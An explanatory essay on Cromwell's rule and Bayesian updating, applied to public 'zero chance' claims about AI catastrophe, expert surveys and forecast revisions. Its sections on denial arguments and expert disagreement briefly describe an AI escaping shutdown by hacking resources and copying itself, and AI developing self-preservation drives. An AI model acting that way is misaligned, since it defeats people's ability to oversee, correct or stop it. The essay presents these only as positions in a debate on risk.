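# Zero-probability claims and Cromwell's rule in arguments about catastrophic AI risk

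## Degrees of belief, Bayes' theorem and Cromwell's rule

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Claims of this form violate what Bayesian statisticians call Cromwell's rule, which is to assign a probability of exactly 0 only to what logic alone can show to be false, and exactly 1 only to what logic alone can show to be true. In Bayesian reasoning, people hold beliefs in degrees and use a fixed formula to revise those degrees as evidence comes in. The belief at issue here concerns an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

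### Probability without a frequency

One common meaning of probability is long-run frequency. An actuary who gives a young driver a 3% chance of a crash this year relies on the records of many thousands of similar drivers. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and, if it took the form of extinction, could happen only once. On a strict frequency interpretation, neither "0%" nor "10%" would be a meaningful probability for such an event.

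The other usage treats a probability as a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this number a credence. Dennis Lindley (1923–2013), the British statistician who named Cromwell's rule, spent much of his career defending this usage. McConway (2014) recalls in *Obituary* that Lindley was convinced applied statistics needed a strong philosophical basis.

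Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, described a way to put a number on a credence by comparing it with the chance of drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 red and white balls. To find your credence that it will rain tomorrow, you ask how many of the balls would have to be red for drawing a red one to seem just as likely to you as rain. If the answer is 30, your credence is 0.3. A credence of one in a million needs a larger urn, with one red ball among a million.

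Lindley's own hard case was the explosion of a nuclear weapon within 50 miles of you next year, which, like an AI catastrophe, has no series of past repetitions to draw on. The natural way to find someone's credence is to offer a prize and see whether the person would rather bet on the event or on a draw from an urn, but a prize of £10,000 is worth much less to somebody fleeing the radiation. The comparison with the urn therefore works only if the person can separate how likely the explosion is from how bad it would be. Lindley did not think the number was easy to find, but he argued that people can sensibly believe there is a distance to the moon before they know how to measure it.

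A person's credence depends on what they know, so two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either making a mistake. But each person's credences must be consistent with one another. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, gave the example of a geneticist who knows that a plant will be red, pink or white. If she gives red a probability of 0.4 and pink 0.2, she must give "coloured" (red or pink) 0.6, just as 40 red balls and 20 pink ones make 60 coloured balls.

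Some Bayesians take a less personal view of probability. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in treating it as an extension of logic to cases where information is incomplete. A probability then measures how strongly the available information supports a claim. The two camps disagree over whether people with the same information must assign the same probability, but Cromwell's rule applies to both because it depends only on the arithmetic they share.

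### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a credence in light of evidence. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the credence in H before the evidence is the prior, P(H), and the credence after it is the posterior, P(H | E), the probability of H given E. Lindley's phrase "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior" means that the posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next.

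The theorem follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose you wake up and wonder whether it rained in the night. Before looking outside, you put the chance at 0.2. Then you see that the pavement is wet. The probability of a wet pavement is 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't, because a street-cleaning lorry sometimes passes. The total probability of a wet pavement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of rain is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

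The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives 9 to 4, which is again a probability of about 0.69. This form separates the person's initial odds from the effect of the evidence. Someone in a desert town who started with odds of 1 to 99 could agree that a wet pavement favours rain by a factor of 9, and would end at 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.08.

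### Why zero stays zero

Put a prior of 0 into the formula and the result takes one line, for any evidence E whose own probability is above zero:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

Giving H a prior of 1 means giving "not H" a prior of 0. By the same argument, "not H" stays at 0, so H stays at 1.

When a hypothesis has probability zero, evidence can only support the remaining explanations. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of a person absolutely sure that Jupiter has no moons. This person may see no reason to look through a telescope, and if they do look and see small bright spots, they will probably attribute them to an optical illusion. Somebody with a credence of exactly zero in an AI catastrophe would be in the same position with any alarming test of an AI system. They might conclude that the test was faulty or that the engineers were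 careless, but they could never count the result as evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

Evidence can raise a tiny prior but not a zero prior. Cook calls this the difference between "a skeptical mind and a closed mind". He retells on a blog an example from the statistician Jim Berger, in which a drunken man says he can call the toss of a coin and then gets ten out of ten right. Suppose you had given one chance in a million to his being able to call every toss, whether by a gift or a trick. Each correct call is twice as probable if he has this ability as if he is guessing, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise your credence to about one in a thousand. Twenty correct calls raise it to roughly one half, and thirty to 99.9%. If you had started at zero, you would still be at zero after any number of correct calls.

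Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice he drew from this algebra, but some writers use it for the algebra itself. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) do so in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, and report two decision-making experiments in which people's judgments seemed not to obey the rule. That finding is about psychology and does not affect the theorem.

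### Lindley's rule

The ordinary rules of probability allow a person to start with a probability of zero. Lindley admitted this in 1980, but he thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence", and he proposed an extra requirement. If a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have probability zero. If it varies continuously, as a length does, the probability density, the curve that spreads belief over the possible values, should be above zero everywhere. This requirement is an addition to the probability calculus, so it needs its own defence, and a person who holds an exact zero is not necessarily contradicting himself.

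Lindley's best-known defence of Cromwell's rule is a joke in the second edition of *Making Decisions*, where he advised the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He wrote that one in a million would be enough, but that a reader who assigned zero would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

Lindley made an exception for logic. Once an accurate calculation has established the millionth digit of π, the right credence is 1 for that digit and 0 for the other nine. *Cromwell's Law*, a page on the University of Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, paraphrases the rule from Lindley's later book of the same name as the website. An event gets a probability of 1 only if logic can prove it true, and 0 only if logic can prove it false. The wording in the 2000 paper is more exact: the probability of A given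 B may equal 1 only if A is a logical consequence of B. This also allows a probability of 1 for what a person already takes as given, since "the coin landed heads" follows from the information that the coin landed heads.

Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts. The rule covers AI catastrophe either way, because whether one will happen is a question about the world, and nobody has shown that such a catastrophe is self-contradictory.

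People can also assign zero probability to something without noticing, by making an assumption that excludes it. In Lindley's example, a scientist watches a long string of digits, each either 0 or 1, and assumes that every digit is an independent fair toss. After a hundred 0s in a row, the scientist's probability that the next digit is a 1 is still one half, because the assumption gave zero credence to every other rate. A more flexible colleague treats the rate of 1s as unknown and excludes no value of it, so after a long run his forecast settles near the observed share of 1s. But if the digits alternate, 0, 1, 0, 1, that share is one half, and he keeps forecasting one half even though the next digit is obvious, because he gave zero credence to the possibility that a digit depends on the one before it.

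Each repair of this kind reveals another excluded possibility. Lindley concluded that people may use a simple model and trust it almost completely, provided they reserve some probability that it is wrong. The same advice applies to AI forecasts, since a forecaster who reasons from a single picture of how the technology will develop may be relying on zero probabilities that he never stated and would not defend if challenged.

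### Cromwell's letter

Oliver Cromwell wrote the letter behind the name at Musselburgh, near Edinburgh, on 3 August 1650. Parliament's side had executed Charles I the year before, and the Church of Scotland, or Kirk, was supporting the return of his son, Charles II. Cromwell, Understanding Uncertainty explains, was camped outside Edinburgh with an army and trying to talk the Kirk out of it. The ministers had rested their case on the Word of God. In the full text, which *Oliver Cromwell on Possibly Being Wrong* reproduces, Cromwell asks whether everything they say is infallibly in agreement with that Word, and then beseeches them, "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken". (In the English of the time the bowels were the seat of compassion.)

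Secondary accounts disagree about the letter's date and recipient. Rasmusen (2009), in *Cromwell's Rule*, quotes an encyclopedia entry in which Cromwell writes to a synod on 5 August. The Cromwell Association's *Letters and speeches*, which follows the 1846 edition of Thomas Carlyle's collection, numbers the letter 129, dates it 3 August and gives the recipient as the General Assembly of the Kirk. A later edition of Carlyle, *Cromwell's Letters and Speeches*, keeps the date but renumbers the letter 136, and its table of contents gives the recipient as the Scots Committee of Estates, a political body. The letter's own heading supports the General Assembly, or its commissioners if the Assembly was not sitting. The title of the pamphlet printed in London that year, *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, also supports the Assembly. One surviving copy of the pamphlet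 has the handwritten note "Aug. 9", which is more likely to be the date a London collector acquired it than the date Cromwell wrote the letter. Many modern quotations also add "that" before "you may be mistaken".

When Lindley borrowed the phrase is less clear. *From Hume to Jaynes* cites a 1972 work of his for the rule, while *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, credits the name to a 1991 one. The 1991 date cannot be right, because Lindley wrote in the May 1980 paper that the requirement "might be called Cromwell's rule". His tentative wording suggests that the name was new then, even if the idea was older.

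Cromwell addressed his plea to his opponents, though he added that he hoped his own side was reflecting too. Lindley's rule applies equally to both sides. A credence of 1 in an AI catastrophe is a credence of 0 in humanity's avoiding one, so a person certain of doom breaks the rule just as a person certain of safety does. Neither person's credence could change in response to new evidence, whether that was an advance in making AI systems safe or a failure.

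The rule also doesn't determine which nonzero probability to assign. Lindley's figure of one in a million for the moon being made of green cheese was an illustration, and he allowed that the probability could be that small without arguing that it should be. Estimates of one in two and one in a trillion for an AI catastrophe both comply with the rule, so choosing between them requires evidence and argument about AI.

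## What people mean by "zero chance" of an AI catastrophe

Cromwell's rule forbids only an exact zero, so whether Huang broke it depends on what he meant. People use "zero chance" loosely. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor wedding tells her guests that there is zero chance of rain. She could mean any of these:

- Rain is impossible, and nothing could make her expect it (an exact zero).
- The chance is so small, say one in a thousand, that she reports it as 0 (a rounded zero).
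- It won't rain before the party ends at midnight, though it may rain next week (zero within a short horizon, the horizon being the period that a probability covers).
- The clouds now overhead can't produce rain, though others may blow in (zero for what exists at present, which in the case of AI means present systems).
- Nobody can put a number on the weather this far ahead, so your 10% is worthless (a rejection of the question).
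- The guests are fretting, and she wants them to stop (reassurance).

These meanings can combine. She may be immovably certain that it will stay dry until midnight, which is an exact zero over a short horizon, and say so to calm people down. Rejecting the question or reassuring the guests doesn't in itself give a probability, so Cromwell's rule doesn't apply to either.

### Jensen Huang

In the September interview with CBS News, Huang said "2030 is not going to be the end of the ...", then "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports both sentences and Huang's reasons. Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but said that the public warnings had no grounding in science, that "scaring people is unnecessary", and that the people giving them must have ulterior motives.

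Huang's claim of zero chance covers only about four years, to the end of 2030. It also concerns "the end of the world", which most listeners would take to mean extinction, so it may not cover a catastrophe in which AI systems took permanent control while people lived on.

He has sometimes given no time horizon. In July 2026 he said it was "complete nonsense" that AI "is going to be the end of humanity", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). This sounds broader than the CBS remark but is weaker in one respect. He was denying a flat prediction that AI will end humanity, which somebody who puts the chance at 5% could also deny.

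Huang had discussed loss of control with the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025. Rogan worried that people "would no longer have control" and would no longer be the "apex species". Huang replied that "it's not going to happen", then said in the next sentence that "it's extremely unlikely". TweakTown's headline about the interview gave only a stronger version of the denial, that an AI doomsday is "never going to happen". But "extremely unlikely" implies a small positive probability, so on this occasion at least, Huang was rounding down to zero when he said it would not happen. TechSpot reported that Huang gave no direct answer when an interviewer asked him about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity.

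Much of what Huang says is about evidence. When President Trump phoned him onstage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not repeat the word but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that this is "a claim about evidence rather than about probability". A lack of evidence for a 10% chance of catastrophe is not evidence that the chance is 0%, and if no number has a scientific basis, zero does not have one either.

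Huang made the same complaint to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Klein had asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang said the 10% was "not grounded on science" and added, "Enough predictions." Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" the month before, because there was too little evidence to calculate anything precise. The two men seem to agree that the evidence is poor, but Huang objects to guessing without better evidence, even though he had given CBS a number of his own only days earlier.

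Huang's other argument to Klein was that the forecasters' "track record is horrible". This does bear on the probability, because if people who predicted disaster have often been wrong, their next prediction deserves less weight. A bad record would lower a credence based on their authority, but could not lower it to exactly zero, since people with bad records are sometimes right.

He also thinks the warnings do harm. In the spring he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026), and he told Klein that such talk could scare young people away from college. He is plainly trying, in part, to reassure people. Neither that aim nor Nvidia's business of selling the chips on which the AI industry runs shows that he privately believes something else. Likewise, his suspicions about the motives of AI companies don't show that their warnings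 are false.

The reading that fits most of this is that Huang was rounding a very small probability down to zero, had a short period in mind, and spoke partly to reassure people. It fits his phrase "extremely unlikely" and a remark that Dina reports, that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of control, although someone could want that because of lesser dangers. Taken alone, though, the CBS sentence is also what someone who thought the probability was exactly zero would say.

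### Gary Marcus and the 2030 deadline

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, also used the date 2030 in his denial, published eight days before CBS released Huang's. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, whose full title ends "by 2030", Marcus (2026) replied that neither Cooper nor the reader needed to worry about "that particular scenario".

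Marcus gave no percentage there, and he limited the claim to a date and to the death of every human. He granted that AI already causes harm and poses "many real risks". He complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse, so he too was countering hype. It is hard to find an exact zero in any of this. The notes to PodRocket's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, describe the dispute as one between a P(doom) of about 50% and one below 1%. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe. The notes suggest that Marcus's is below 1%, though the wording is the podcast's.

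He had put it differently three years earlier. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that extinction did not worry him much "at least for now", because he found the scenarios too vague. This is close to a denial about present systems, which stops applying whenever somebody builds a different kind of system, whether next spring or in thirty years. Huang's and Marcus's 2030 claims, by contrast, cover whatever anyone builds before the deadline, so they depend on some view of how fast the technology will advance.

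In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the writer Philip Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed, and says it is time to challenge it. A story's origin can be a good reason to distrust it, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is.

### Andreessen, Booch and LeCun

Published lists of P(doom) figures put the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%. That number comes without a time horizon or a reason, so his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* is a better guide to his thinking. He wrote there that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", which is a mistake about what kind of thing something is. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no more motive to kill anybody than a toaster has.

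Of these denials, Andreessen's has the best claim to an exact zero, because Lindley's rule exempts what logic can rule out. If "a computer program wants something" were a contradiction in terms, a credence of 0 in it would be justified. But the exemption would cover only that claim. People could use an AI system without any wants to design a pathogen. A program could also pursue a goal the way a chess program pursues checkmate, and resist interference with it, whether or not "wanting" is the right word. To get from the category error to a zero for AI catastrophe, Andreessen would also need to rule out these routes, and whether they are possible is a question of fact.

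In 2023, the American software engineer Grady Booch compared his P(doom) to the probability of "all the oxygen in my room spontaneously moving to a corner" and suffocating him. This is physically possible. A small bedroom holds more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, moving more or less at random. If the corner is an eighth of the room, each molecule has a one in eight chance of being there, and the chance that all of them are there at once is one eighth multiplied by itself more than 10²⁶ times. As a decimal, that number starts with about 90 trillion trillion zeros after the point.

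The probability in Booch's comparison is above zero, so it technically satisfies Cromwell's rule. But it is so small that no evidence people could ever collect would offset it, so it would hardly help him to learn. He probably meant the comparison as a vivid way of saying "negligible", in which case it is a rounded zero.

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01% (one in 10,000) in 2024 and called it "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". These two claims set very different limits. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) cites two estimates of the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction in the next hundred years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about one in a million, and the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who worked from the record of impacts on the moon, at about one in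 300 million. LeCun's 0.01% is a hundred times Ord's figure and 30,000 times Salotti's.

Both statements can be true, since a probability below one in a million is also below one in 10,000. But someone who puts the probability at one in 50,000 could accept the percentage but not the asteroid comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes LeCun as believing that the probability is "effectively zero", citing a 2023 post under the looser label "P(doom) < 1%". These formulas cover probabilities from one in a hundred down to less than one in a million, and none of them requires exactly zero.

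### Arguments behind the denials

Critics of the idea of AI catastrophe have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated three of the critics' arguments as numbered premises and conclusions, looked for weak steps, and found all three arguments inadequate. They use "existential risk" to mean mainly human extinction. Risto Uuk is not a neutral party, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

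The premises of their Distraction Argument are that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives the leading role in policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems. Its conclusion is that such talk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the causal links. California's governor, for example, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks in 2024 and signed others about deepfakes. Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that the risk is imaginary, because a real 10% risk could distract people just as much.

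According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. On this view, we have reason to reduce these failings anyway, so we need not spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if building a machine nobody can control counts as a human failing, the first premise is true but almost uninformative, and we may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. If it doesn't count, the premise is false because some dangers have other causes. Either way, the argument doesn't assign catastrophe a low probability. It assumes there is a risk and is about how to reduce it.

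The argument that comes closest to a denial is about checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others add further points at which people could step in. An AI system would depend on human labour for its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without people, and it could not use weapons that nobody had given it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

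Swoboda and colleagues answer that relying on the later checkpoints means underestimating a superintelligence, which by definition would far outdo humans at planning and persuasion. It could hack its way to resources and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This will not convince a sceptic who doubts that such a system is possible. Their point about the early checkpoints does not depend on that possibility. To refrain from building a dangerous system, people have to recognise that it is dangerous and then agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. Opinion in the industry has since shifted. Hong notes that by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a slowdown.

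Even if every checkpoint is real, it follows only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, not that they are certain to. Suppose there are five checkpoints and each has a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, all five fail one time in 100,000. If one cause, such as a race between companies, weakens all of them, that probability could be much higher. An argument of this form can support a small, perhaps very small, probability of catastrophe, but not zero.

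Some critics who use these arguments never say "zero". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her view of the danger may be no different in substance from Huang's or Booch's, but it is consistent with Cromwell's rule.

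### How many researchers say zero

The best-known figures on what AI researchers believe come from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. In the most general version of the question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because of a minority of high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

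If the fifth percentile, at the bottom of that range, is 0%, then at least one respondent in twenty, or about 66 people, answered 0% or a figure that rounds to it. Outright denial is therefore a real position among AI researchers, though a minority one, since half of them answered 5% or more. The survey can't separate exact zeros from rounded ones, and a researcher whose credence is one in 10,000 may well type "0" when asked for a percentage.

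The question also set no time limit. A researcher who answered 5% could fully agree with Huang's statement about 2030 and still expect the danger to come in 2060. A version limited to the next 100 years also had a median answer of 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. Neither version measured what researchers think about a period as short as Huang's.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general question word for word. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and required a best estimate, a 90% interval and a short explanation. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models'. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at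 the bottom of the price range to 13.2% at the top.

Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The result should therefore not count as 241 separate judgments against the deniers. Kauk also used a single English prompt, and he cautions that a model's output is not a belief. The result does show that a person who asks a chatbot about the risk will usually get a figure near 10%, and little indication that a fair number of human experts answer zero.

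### Why experts disagree

Field tried to find out why the numbers differ so much. He emailed about 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that also funded the study. He asked participants to rate how far they agreed with nine statements, before and after reading a short text, but didn't ask them for a probability.

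The answers fell into two clusters. Some participants saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 35% that we can always turn AI off. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of those who think the danger is exaggerated do not dismiss it.

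The tool view resembles Andreessen's position and Schmidt's old one. Field's participants also support a denial about present systems, since only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Field warns that rapid progress may have invalidated survey answers from just a few years ago, and the same could be true of his own.

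He found that the participants least worried about catastrophe knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, which is the expectation that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among participants familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

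Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, and sceptics could know less because people who think a danger is unreal have little reason to read about it. The small group of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and hold the strongest views, may also account for part of the correlation. The most worried participants, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

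In the reading test, Field randomly assigned each participant to one of four texts. Three were warnings, including a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why it is hard to give machines the right goals, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and only 87 reached the last part of the survey. With so few readers and such short texts, the test can't show whether participants' minds were closed or the passages were just not very persuasive.

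## What an exact zero does to learning, agreement, bets and scores

The four main arguments against assigning a probability of exactly zero concern learning, agreement between people, bets, and the scoring of forecasts. Each rests on its own premises, so a person can reject one and still accept the others.

### Learning

Someone who reads a warning about AI and doesn't change their mind may have a credence of exactly zero in a catastrophe, or a very low one. The two are hard to tell apart after a single text. More evidence makes them easier to distinguish, because it can raise a very low credence but not a zero. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds.

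The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds. In logarithms to base 10, a credence of one half (odds of 1 to 1) has log-odds of 0. A credence of 99% is about +2, 1% is about −2, and one in a million is about −6. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

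Evidence that is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false adds 1 to a person's base-10 log-odds, wherever they started. The log-odds of 1% and one in a million are 4 units apart, as far apart as those of 50% and 99.99%, though both look like almost nothing on the ordinary scale. Log-odds fall without limit as a credence approaches 0 and rise without limit as it approaches 1, so 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity.

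Suppose three people have different priors for the same claim and then see five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Together, the evidence adds 5 to each person's log-odds.

| Prior | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| One in a million | −6 | −1 | about 9% |
| 1% | −2 | +3 | about 99.9% |

After two pieces of evidence, the person who started at 1% is at about 50%. The person who started at one in a million has reached only one in 10,000, and might seem to a friend as dogmatic as the person who started at zero. After three more pieces, those two are easy to tell apart, because the person who started at zero is still at zero.

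A person who starts from any finite log-odds would also need infinitely strong evidence to reach a probability of 0 or 1, according to Arbital's page on the rule. So a person who says that years of studying AI have brought him to exactly zero has either rounded or started there. The exception is evidence that would be impossible if the claim were true. If people are alive on 1 January 2031, that will refute the claim that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2030, but nobody has such evidence yet.

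The example depends heavily on the results being independent. Assuming the claim is true, one result must not change the probability of the next, and the same must hold assuming it is false. Five newspaper stories about one laboratory test fail this condition. Once you have read the first, the other four are just as likely whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The person who started at 1% should end at about 9%, not 99.9%, and the person who started at one in a million should end at one in 100,000.

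The argument from learning has two premises: that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and that evidence for the claim might turn up. People can also abandon a prior and start again, which weakens the first premise. The argument also counts equally against a credence above zero but too small for any real evidence to offset, such as the one in Grady Booch's oxygen comparison, which has log-odds of around minus 90 trillion trillion.

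### Forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026

Two prominent AI forecasts moved a long way within a few days in November 2026. Both are timelines, which estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, not how likely a catastrophe is. Somebody could bring their timeline forward by years without changing their P(doom).

One came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Then METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding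 up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Roughly, this means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

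One of the forecasters' methods was a very literal form of Bayesian updating. Their model generates many possible courses of AI progress. They left the model unchanged and discarded every course that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining courses, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. If the model had given a speed-up of 1.7 zero probability, no courses would have remained. The forecasters would have had to build another model, which is what abandoning a prior means in practice. They also looked for faults in the model, as people should when something happens that they had thought very unlikely.

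The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change three days later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalled that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030. AI's success in mathematics influenced him most, because he thinks much of AI research consists of similarly well-defined problems with checkable answers.

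The two announcements are not independent evidence. Patel also cited the METR report, and he thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on the essay. A reader who updated on the AI Futures Project's announcement and then updated by the same amount on Patel's would count METR's estimate twice.

A revised forecast can also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new dates could be wrong too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, so all three of these revisions went in the same direction. That could easily be chance, but if forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should revise their forecasts now.

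### Agreement

Later that month Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that an "intelligence explosion" produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds, but no amount of evidence could do that if he had said zero.

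David Blackwell and Lester Dubins generalised this point in a 1962 theorem on the "merging of opinions". Suppose two people start with different beliefs, see the same unending stream of evidence, and revise by Bayes' theorem. If they agree at the outset on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging. This means that, with enough evidence, even the largest difference between their probabilities for future events becomes as small as you like. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarised the result as agreement among all rational "(and not too opinionated)" agents who have enough data in common.

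A coin example in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows what happens without the condition. One observer is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that the figure is 75%. After they watch 500 tosses together, their forecasts for the next toss are still 30% and 75%, and the gap of 45 percentage points will remain after 5 million tosses. Both regard any finite run of heads and tails as possible, so no single toss can prove either of them wrong. But each gives zero probability to every long-run share of heads except the one they are certain of.

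QuantEcon also simulated two observers who disagree more at first but rule nothing out. The sceptic starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and the optimist 89%. After 600 tosses of a coin that really lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed rate of heads.)

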